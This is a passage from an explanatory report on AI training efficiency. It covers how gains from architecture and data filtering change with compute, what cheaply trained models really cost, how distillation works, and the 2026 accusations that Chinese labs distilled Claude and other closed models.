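Most of the curation experiments in the previous section used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Leading models take many thousands of times as much compute to train, and the multipliers may differ at that scale. Efficiency gains that grow with compute help the largest developers most and move them further ahead, while gains that shrink help small developers most. Experiments suggest that the gains from the biggest improvements in network design have grown with scale, while the benefit of strict data filtering shrinks.

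### Gains from better network designs

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much individual design changes improve training efficiency. They replaced one modern component at a time in a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters with an alternative, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. The modern optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) gave a factor of 1.67 over a simpler one, a newer way of encoding token positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

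These gains overlap heavily. Reverting four components separately implied that a model without all four would need 3.55 times the compute, but when the team reverted them together, it needed 1.33 times. Overlap of this kind is why the total gain over an older type of network, reported in the first section, was 7.9-fold rather than 21.7-fold. The team compares the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because the parts don't suit each other, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

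The team then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with compute. Reverting the four components barely altered how quickly loss fell, so those gains seem roughly constant over the range tested. The older type of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), behaved differently. It processes text one token at a time, and it improved more slowly with compute than the Transformer did:

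LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

Here 1.9 is the assumed floor on loss. When the two losses are equal, the multiplier is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to get within 3.4 of the floor and 29 times to get within 2.5.

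A steeper curve also makes a lead in compute more valuable. A developer with 1,000 times a rival's compute would have 37% less loss above the floor with LSTMs and 47% less with Transformers.

The gain from correcting the balance between parameters and tokens, described in the first section, also grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the multiplier, which gives about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰ and 3.4 at 10²². The formula assumes that developers had previously followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, but for many models it is unclear how developers actually split their budgets before the correction. At the chip speed and November 2026 price used earlier, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $200 and one of 10²² about $20,000, so the correction was worth little to anyone training very small models.

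To estimate total progress, the team extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the corrected balance contributes 3.7, and all the constant gains together contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically, as suits factors that multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

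The figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the figure ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have made no similar effort for LSTMs.

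Developers of large models are wary of such small experiments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, says that tests on models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave little signal. But Reflection AI was looking for improvements of a few per cent, and the difference between LSTMs and Transformers is far larger. The experiments comparing those two architectures are therefore reasonable evidence that the gain grew with scale, but weak evidence of how large it became.

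### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all have the same design but are trained with more compute each year. The design is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token. They estimate that it is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at any scale.

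The multiplier is 2 every year when measured against ordinary Transformers, so progress is zero. It rises by about 63% a year against LSTMs, even though no one has invented anything during that time, because budgets rise and LSTMs compare worse at larger budgets.

This complicates the estimates from released models, including the 2.7-fold yearly rate from 2024. Training compute grew over the period as methods improved, so the yearly rate may partly reflect the growth in compute. If so, the rate would fall when that growth slowed, and a developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained far less than the average suggests.

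Progress on small models can still be fast when people work on it directly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers race to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and early 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to about three and the number of training tokens from 10 billion to less than 1 billion. Some of the time saved came from faster chip code, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. The contestants also tuned their methods to a single model size, so their techniques might help much less in a large run.

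For a follower trying to match an earlier training run, the multiplier that matters is the one at that run's budget. If a leader spent heavily to reach some capability with an old method, and a new method has a large multiplier at that budget, the cost of repeating the result falls by that factor. This holds even for a small laboratory, provided it can afford the reduced cost. A gain that grows with scale can therefore widen the gap between leaders and followers while making older leading capabilities much cheaper to copy.

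Small laboratories may have more trouble discovering gains that appear only at large scale, because a design that produces them can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. These laboratories would then depend on larger developers to find and publish such designs.

### Why the best filter depends on the budget

The gain from better data might also grow with compute. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed that discarding redundant training examples, given a good enough way of ranking them, could make error fall exponentially with the amount of data, rather than as a power of it, as under an ordinary scaling law. The efficiency multiplier would then have no upper limit. No effect this large has been shown for language data. Gundlach and colleagues note that when the DCLM team compared web datasets in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most of the older ones were within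 a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal et al., 2024) studied models that connect images with text and found that the best filter depended on how much compute the developer had. A model learns quickly from a small, clean dataset, but each further pass over it adds less. A developer with a lot of compute does better with a looser filter, which provides more material that the model hasn't seen.

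Filtered text can also run out as compute grows. DCLM's filtered corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 190 billion parameters uses the whole corpus in one pass, which takes about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer with more compute has to repeat the text, loosen the filter or find other sources. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that the returns from repetition diminish after about four passes.

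### Training without a filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They measured the lowest loss that any model could reach with a given dataset, regardless of how much compute it used. They had far too little compute to train on the whole web until a model could learn nothing more from it, so they took random samples of an unfiltered crawl and filtered each one. A model can quickly exhaust a sample of 670 million tokens, which simulates on a small scale the situation of a future developer who has used up the web.

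The researchers compared the raw sample with five filtered versions. A filter for English text kept 28% of the tokens, one for repeated passages kept 45%, and one for common English words kept 50%. A reconstruction of the RefinedWeb pipeline, which combines these filters with similar ones, kept 13%, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1%. Across the study, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, varied the number of passes over the data, and tuned a setting that limits overfitting. They measured loss on separate collections of general web pages, educational pages and synthetic text.

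As compute increased, raw text went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. The 15-million-parameter model trained on raw text never caught up with those trained on most of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. With 330 million or more parameters, models trained on raw text eventually overtook those trained on all five, and larger models did so sooner. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text reached the lowest loss. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

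The DCLM filter was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it kept only about 14 million tokens of a 670-million-token sample. Mohri and colleagues therefore ran another test with 100 million DCLM tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Large models trained for long enough still did better with the raw sample.

They also added two kinds of junk to the raw text: random strings of invented words, and additional web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt small models. The harm from the invented words faded as models grew, while the shuffled pages eventually helped. At 330 million parameters, models trained on most of the mixtures with shuffled pages did better than the model trained without them after about 11 billion tokens. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are related.

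Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can handle bad text with components that don't interfere with what it learns from good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. A model with too little capacity must do worse on some of the tasks, but one with enough capacity fits them all, so the useless tasks don't reduce its performance on the useful ones.

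A model may, however, learn a false statement that appears often in its training data, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France. To check how common such statements are, the team searched the crawl for pages related to test questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. The check was brief, and it is weak evidence about subjects where misinformation is common.

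Even so, current developers have little reason to abandon filters. As samples grew, the training needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rose much faster than sample size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass over 670 million tokens to beat the best result with RefinedWeb, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore took about 150 times as much training. With the largest raw sample, an 80-million-parameter model never beat the best RefinedWeb result.

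Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that training on raw text would beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite, and it would cost about $2 trillion at the chip speed and price used in this reference. A model trained with that much compute on four passes over the crawl would have around 170 trillion parameters.

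The extrapolation covers only RefinedWeb, because the team didn't measure how the crossing point for stricter filters changes with sample size. The experiments used ordinary dense Transformers, which apply all their parameters to every token, whereas many recent large models are mixtures of experts. The experiments also left out post-training and synthetic data, and adding high-quality synthetic text could postpone the point at which raw web text becomes useful.

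### Weighing quality against repetition

The simplest way to put data quality into a scaling law is to treat poor data as a smaller amount of good data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

where Q is 1 for perfectly clean data and lower for corrupted data, and γ measures how much quality matters. In this law, a given improvement in Q is always worth the same percentage of extra tokens. It therefore can't explain why the best filter changes with the budget, which requires a term for repetition.

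Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, include such a term. They divide a corpus into tiers by quality and calculate how much information a model gains from each one. Leaving out a factor that is the same for every dataset at a given budget, the total is

I = Σ f × M × (1 − e^(−aR))

For each tier, f is the information per token, M is the number of distinct tokens the model trains on, and R is the average number of times it trains on each one. The rate a depends on the model's size and the length of training. The term in brackets rises towards 1 as R grows, so each repeat adds less than the one before. Loss is proportional to I^−0.0441.

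As an example with invented numbers, suppose a corpus of 1 trillion tokens has three tiers. The best 100 billion tokens have f = 3, the next 400 billion have f = 1.5, and the remaining 500 billion have f = 0.6. The value of a is fixed at 0.3 throughout, which is a simplification. A strict filter keeps only the top tier, a moderate one keeps the top two, and each developer samples evenly from what remains.

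| Training budget | Strict filter | Moderate filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion tokens | **0.078** | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.285 | **0.406** | 0.311 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.300 | 0.898 | **1.140** |

Only the budget changes from row to row, while the quality of the text stays the same. At the smallest budget, no text repeats, and the strict filter gives 2.5 times as much information as no filter and a loss about 4% lower. At 1 trillion tokens, training repeats the strictly filtered text ten times, and more repetition would add almost no information. At 10 trillion, it repeats that text 100 times, and training without a filter gives a loss about 6% lower than training with the strict one.

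Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, fitted the law to 27 training runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The law then predicted the loss of larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. One 850-million-parameter model was trained on the best 5% of the corpus about 16 times, and another of the same size about 10 times. They did equally well early on, but the model with more repetition finished with the higher loss.

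Under the law, strict filtering works best at these sizes, and the best data can be worth repeating many times before ordinary data becomes the better choice. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the law's best mixture took 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of the corpus, 49% from the next 15% and only 1% from the rest. If the training set is as large as the corpus, as in the team's usual setup, that mixture repeats the top 5% about ten times.

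Repeating data can also make a model worse, which the InfoLaw formula doesn't allow for. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. Dense models with 80 million parameters could be trained on the same text about eight times with little damage. Mixtures of experts with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four repeats, and at 32 they did worse than the dense models, which they normally outperform. At high repetition rates, the models memorised the training text while their loss on new text rose.

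The damage from repeating text depended on a model's total parameters, including those inactive on any given token. The component that assigns tokens to experts also fixed its assignments early in training, so each expert kept training on the same small part of the text. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, let mixtures of experts outperform dense models even at 64 repeats. No remedy fully matched training on text without repeats.

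Jha and colleagues also compared one pass over raw text with 32 passes over filtered text, because the DCLM filter keeps about one token in 40. Raw text worked better, but they expect a moderate filter with some repetition to beat both. The finding agrees with the general result of Mohri and colleagues and extends it to mixtures of experts, though the comparison used models with only 80 million active parameters.

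Moderate repetition of good text seems safe. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) studied German, which has less web text than English. Models with 350 million parameters kept their advantage from strict filtering in training runs of up to 200 billion tokens. One of the filtered sets was repeated about three times, well within the range that dense models tolerated in Jha and colleagues' experiments. The benefit depended on the filter, since repeating lower-quality text didn't help.

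Developers can also keep weaker text and label it. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on a five-point scale and put the grade at the start of each one. A model trained on these documents learned what text of each grade looks like, so users could ask it for the highest grade. Labelling part of the data for a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7. In further training on mathematics and code, the method matched ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute used for grading.

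Cui and colleagues found that labelling only part of the training data worked about as well as labelling all of it. They continued training an existing model on a general mixture, and its average score was 53.1 when they labelled only the mathematics and code (about 15% of the data), 53.2 when they labelled everything, and 46.8 when they labelled nothing. They conclude that the method works best in subjects that involve structured reasoning or have clear differences in quality.

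### Evidence from a larger training run

Reflection AI's report on Beam is the best public account of how a developer handles this trade-off at large scale. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active on each token, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, slightly less than that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

Reflection AI tested changes on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Small models normally train on less text and so repeat less of it, which would hide the harm a strict filter can do by leaving a large model with too little text and forcing it to repeat more. The company shrank the dataset along with the model so that each test repeated its text about as often as the final run would.

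Reflection AI sorted English web text by quality into 20 tiers of equal size. Keeping only the top three tiers worked best for the smallest models tested, while keeping the top six worked best for the largest. Because the final run would be much bigger than any of these tests, the company kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text. The trend supports the prediction that larger models do best with looser filters, but the company chose nine tiers by judgement rather than by measuring what worked best at the final scale.

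The final dataset was still heavily filtered. Reflection AI began with about 101 trillion tokens of general English text, and removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion. Rules for discarding poor pages cut this to 14.9 trillion, and selecting nine tiers left 6.7 trillion, less than 7% of the original. Reflection AI used more than 10²⁴ FLOP but had moved only a little way towards the unfiltered training that Mohri and colleagues describe.

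Within the nine tiers, the company repeated better text more often, up to about twice. This was roughly 10% more efficient than sampling evenly. Its quality classifier had an average multiplier of 1.35 over DCLM's across the test models. Better ways of ranking text can therefore still help large developers, even as they keep more of the text.

Standard filters can also remove text that a developer wants. Reflection AI found that one widely used set of rules would have discarded 80–88% of the web pages on science, code and mathematics in its final dataset. Reflection AI had separated these subjects from general text and written different rules for each. For a capability that depends on technical knowledge, the choice of filter may matter as much as how strict it is.

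### Who gains from each kind of improvement

Filtering probably helps small developers most, because they don't run short of good text. Some developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600, which they take from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, one pass over DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens is enough to train a 6.3-billion-parameter model. The run takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and costs roughly $300,000 at the price used earlier. Developers with smaller budgets can use a strict public filter without repeating any documents.

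A small developer that trained on unfiltered data would waste much of its budget. *FLUX* reports that 530-million-parameter models trained on web text selected only by URL and language did worse throughout training than models trained on two standard filtered datasets. Those runs took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to the scale of the September 2026 experiment in which newer data helped more than newer designs.

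Large developers lose some of this benefit as they loosen their filters, which should narrow their lead. But they can compensate in ways that small developers can't easily copy. Reflection AI, for instance, used clusters of chips to convert many PDF documents into training text. Large developers can also pay for synthetic data or expert-written material, so they may still have enough good data when filtered web pages run short.

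By contrast, the largest improvements in network design, at least up to 2023, helped more at higher compute budgets and increased the advantage that a given lead in compute provides. But those designs are public, so they also help anyone trying to match an earlier result. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the same tension in their own work, noting that more efficient training broadens access but also makes it easier to train capable models with limited oversight.

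Nobody has published a controlled comparison of filters or network designs at the scale of the largest training runs. The largest run that Mohri and colleagues cite used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 150 times as much as Beam. Beam is a single model with one filter setting, so its results can't show whether six or twelve tiers would have been better than nine. The calculations by Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning and newer ways of scaling mixtures of experts, either of which might help more at large budgets.

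## What cheaply trained models cost and what they borrowed

Developers sometimes publish the price of a single training run. This shows that one group got a result once, but not how fast costs generally fall or how easily another group could repeat the result. Many published prices also leave out most of the project's spending, and many cheap models depend on stronger models that somebody else paid to train.

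### Runs for less than $2,000

People who train models with their own money often aim to beat GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In September 2026 one person beat its score with a run that cost $998. At the November 2026 price, $998 buys about 338 hours on an H100, or 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the chip speed used in the first section.

Karpathy's nanochat project had already beaten GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests, for $73. According to Karpathy's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, while nanochat took 3.04 hours on eight H100s. Contributors had tuned nanochat specifically to beat GPT-2's CORE score, partly with techniques from the NanoGPT speedrun, so $73 is a poor guide to what a newcomer would spend on a first attempt.

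The $73 also excludes the cost of the training data. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the low cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. The data is FineWeb-Edu, which other people had already collected and filtered.

Hugging Face's *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.7 billion parameters, 0.34 billion of them active. Volunteers took turns training it on one rented GPU at a time, for $180–260 in total. On five of seven tests, it beat dense models that were also trained on 5.4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that much pretraining should cost about $23. The actual total may be higher partly because small runs often use only a fraction of a chip's speed, and it presumably covers more than pretraining.

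The company Sapient spent about $1,500 training HRM-Text, a 1-billion-parameter model that replaces the Transformer with a recurrent design. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers say they trained a foundation model from scratch for about $1,500*, the model competes with much larger open models on some benchmarks. Sapient trained it only on pairs of instructions and responses. These pairs resemble benchmark questions far more than ordinary web pages do, so some of the saving probably comes from specialisation.

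### Magic's half-million-dollar run

Magic, a company that develops coding models, makes a much larger claim. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, the pretrained version of a strong open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of GPT-3's training compute, and cost about $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips. That cost is plausible, since the H100 speed and price used earlier would give about $330,000 for the same compute. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and it did better than every open base model Magic tested. Magic estimates that DeepSeek's recipe would need over $100 million to match that result.

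Magic compared the models by their loss on held-out text, measured in bits per byte, which allows fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The text included private code from Magic and other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data. The table gives the compute multiplier of Magic's recipe over each open model.

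| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The multiplier ranges from 12 to 127, depending on the text and the rival. Magic chose its data to favour software and AI research over subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people, and its advantage is larger in code than in general knowledge. A developer can lower the loss on code by training on more code and less news, so part of the 50-fold figure reflects Magic's priorities rather than better methods. The Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote the solutions in the last row, so a model trained on a lot of AI-written mathematics would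 predict them more easily.

Small differences in loss also produce large multipliers. On private code, Magic's loss fell from 0.222 to 0.202 bits per byte as compute rose from about 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, and another tenfold increase lowered it only to 0.194. An error of 0.002 in DeepSeek's score would change the multiplier by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8, depending on the direction of the error.

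DeepSeek V4 Pro is also not Magic's most efficient rival. Magic puts Kimi K3 at 2.5 times the efficiency of Kimi K2, which would cut Magic's 31-fold advantage on code to about 12-fold.

Even a 12-fold gain would be a big step for a company without a giant cluster. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model's architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, whose effects multiplied. The total therefore can't be credited to curation alone. The comparison covers only base models, so it doesn't show how good an assistant or agent Magic could build from its base model.

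### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The best-known cheap training run, for DeepSeek's V3, is now two years old. In its December 2024 report, DeepSeek broke down the 2.788 million GPU-hours mentioned in the first section, all on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total was $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training and left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

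Many people nevertheless read it as the full cost of building a leading model, especially after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. That September, DeepSeek published a separate figure of $294,000 for R1 in *Nature*. Of this, $202,000 paid for an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. R1 also depended on V3, which had cost 19 times as much.

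These were still low prices for what the models could do. At November 2026 H100 prices, the GPU-hours for V3 and R1 together would cost about $8.7 million, compared with $91 million for the Llama 3.1 run.

### What a headline price leaves out

Developers rarely succeed on the first attempt. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, including a run that the team had to restart after 1 trillion tokens. The main run took 276,480 H100-hours. Although the team used mostly known methods, experiments, debugging and the restart took another 161,280 hours, which added 58%. At $2.95 an hour, the main run alone would cost $0.8 million, and all the computing together would cost $1.3 million.

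Finding a new training method can cost far more than using it. The AI company Prime Intellect set AI agents to work on a small speedrun in which they could change the optimiser and a few other settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. At the H100's hourly price, that chip time would cost over $40,000, while the run they shortened costs a few dollars. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs also account for a minority of research and development compute at leading companies.

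Some discoveries are much cheaper. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, which would cost on the order of $2,000 at current prices, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Among the innovations that took substantial compute, the amount required doubled every year. These estimates rely on the experiments that researchers report, and few people publish their failures, so the true amounts are probably higher.

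Salaries, data and post-training are additional costs. The estimate below shows roughly how these costs add up for Magic's project, from late 2024, when its early attempts to scale up kept failing, to September 2026. The cost of the final runs comes from Magic, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two final runs | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
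| Final runs as a share of all compute | 63% (as for SmolLM3) | 25% | 10% |
| Experiments and failed runs | $2.6 million | $13.5 million | $40.5 million |
| Staff for 21 months | 15 people at $300,000 a year: $7.9 million | 25 at $400,000: $17.5 million | 40 at $500,000: $35 million |
| Data | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$16 million** | **$38.5 million** | **$90 million** |

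The middle estimate is 77 times the advertised $0.5 million, before any post-training. But the omitted costs would be a much smaller obstacle to somebody who already had the recipe, because they would avoid most of them. Five engineers working for six months would cost about $1 million at the middle salary, and the run with SmolLM3's rate of extra computing would add $0.8 million.

### How distillation and synthetic data work

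A follower can also borrow directly from a finished model through distillation. The developer chooses a strong model, the teacher, and writes or collects prompts that cover the skills the new model should have. The teacher generates an answer to each prompt, often with its reasoning written out. The developer then removes bad answers, for example by checking mathematics against known solutions or running code, and trains the smaller model, the student, to predict the remaining answers.

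If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token v, the student can learn from all of them by minimising

loss = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.08. The student learns the answer, and also that Sydney is the likeliest mistake. Public interfaces usually return little more than text, so a developer who distils a closed model has only the word "Canberra" to train on and needs more examples.

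DistilBERT, the compressed language model from 2019 mentioned in the first section, used the probabilities. Later developers relied more on generated text, known as synthetic data. For phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, Microsoft researchers combined about 6 billion tokens of filtered web text with about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written. Their 2023 paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, reports that the model solved 50.6% of the programming problems in a test called HumanEval after four days of training on eight A100 chips.

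Curation can greatly shrink the borrowed dataset. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A Gemini reasoning model wrote the solutions. The team then trained an existing open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the 1,000 examples for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and was not substantially better than training on the 1,000.

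By 2026 developers were also distilling their own models into one another. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash on about 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains that the company then built a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, using worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek V4*, a guide to the model, describes the specialists as teachers and calls the method on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the student is corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. DeepSeek paid for both the teachers and the student, so distillation here moved abilities between models within one company.

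### Counting the stronger model's compute

Whether a distilled model was cheap depends on which compute is counted. With D tokens of generated text, a teacher with N_T active parameters, and n models that share the teacher, the full bill is

C_total = C_student + 2N_T D + C_teacher/n

The middle term is the compute used to generate the text. DistilBERT's thirtyfold saving disappears if we count all of BERT's training, because the total is then at least 103% of the compute used to train BERT.

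phi-1's own training took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If GPT-3.5 was as large as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, writing a billion tokens took another 3.5 × 10²⁰, nearly as much again. Training GPT-3 itself took about 800 times as much as training phi-1.

The contrast is greatest for s1. Its seven GPU-hours of training cost about $20, but its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, had trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at the November 2026 price. Neither figure includes the cost of Gemini.

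As with the estimates from released models, the smaller figure suits questions about access and the larger one suits questions about the frontier.

Reinforcement learning makes borrowed answers more valuable. A developer has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times and reinforces the attempts that work. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and each is 2,000 tokens long, the developer generates 400,000 tokens to find one good answer. A follower who buys that answer through a public interface pays for only 2,000 tokens.

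### Why copying doesn't put a follower ahead

Distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that reached this minimum would reproduce the teacher, including its mistakes, and further training on the same target would not improve it. In practice, students usually perform somewhat worse than their teachers. The s1 model, for example, scored 56.7% on the AIME, while its Gemini teacher scored 60.0%.

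In DeepSeek's 2025 experiments with R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the same competition. A Qwen model of that size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly. Training on R1's outputs clearly worked better for a small model, but the resulting model still scored below R1 itself, which reached 79.8%.

A student model can outperform its teacher if the developer adds something beyond the teacher's output. phi-1 scored slightly higher on HumanEval than its teacher, GPT-3.5 (50.6% against 47%), but most of its training text was filtered human writing, and it specialised in short Python programs. A developer can also keep only answers that pass an automatic check, combine several teachers with different strengths, or continue with reinforcement learning. These additions take compute and expertise, but a developer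 that has saved money by copying will have more of both available.

Timing also limits followers, who can't distil a model until they have access to it. By then, its developer may be training the next one. If leaders stopped offering their best models to the public, followers would have to distil older ones.

### Accusations of copying in 2026

The legal and political argument about distillation concerns closed models whose terms of use forbid it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic called distillation generally legitimate but objected to the false accounts and to the use of Claude from China, where it doesn't offer the model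 commercially.

Anthropic said some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training examples like those for s1. Others had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic cited internet addresses and account details that matched senior Moonshot staff as evidence of who was responsible. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

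The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the companies gained. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek V4-Pro trained on, according to The Decoder. At the $25 per million output tokens that The Decoder lists for Claude Opus 4.6, they would cost about $800,000, and DeepSeek's share would be $7,500. But small datasets can have large effects, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples to improve greatly at mathematics. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend in significant part on such extraction, but its exchange counts can't establish how large that part is.

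The public was not very sympathetic. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

In June, Anthropic told US officials or lawmakers, in a letter seen by Reuters, that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the story in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek in February, and on 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

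The accused companies had not responded by 20 July, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper. It said that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of pretraining.

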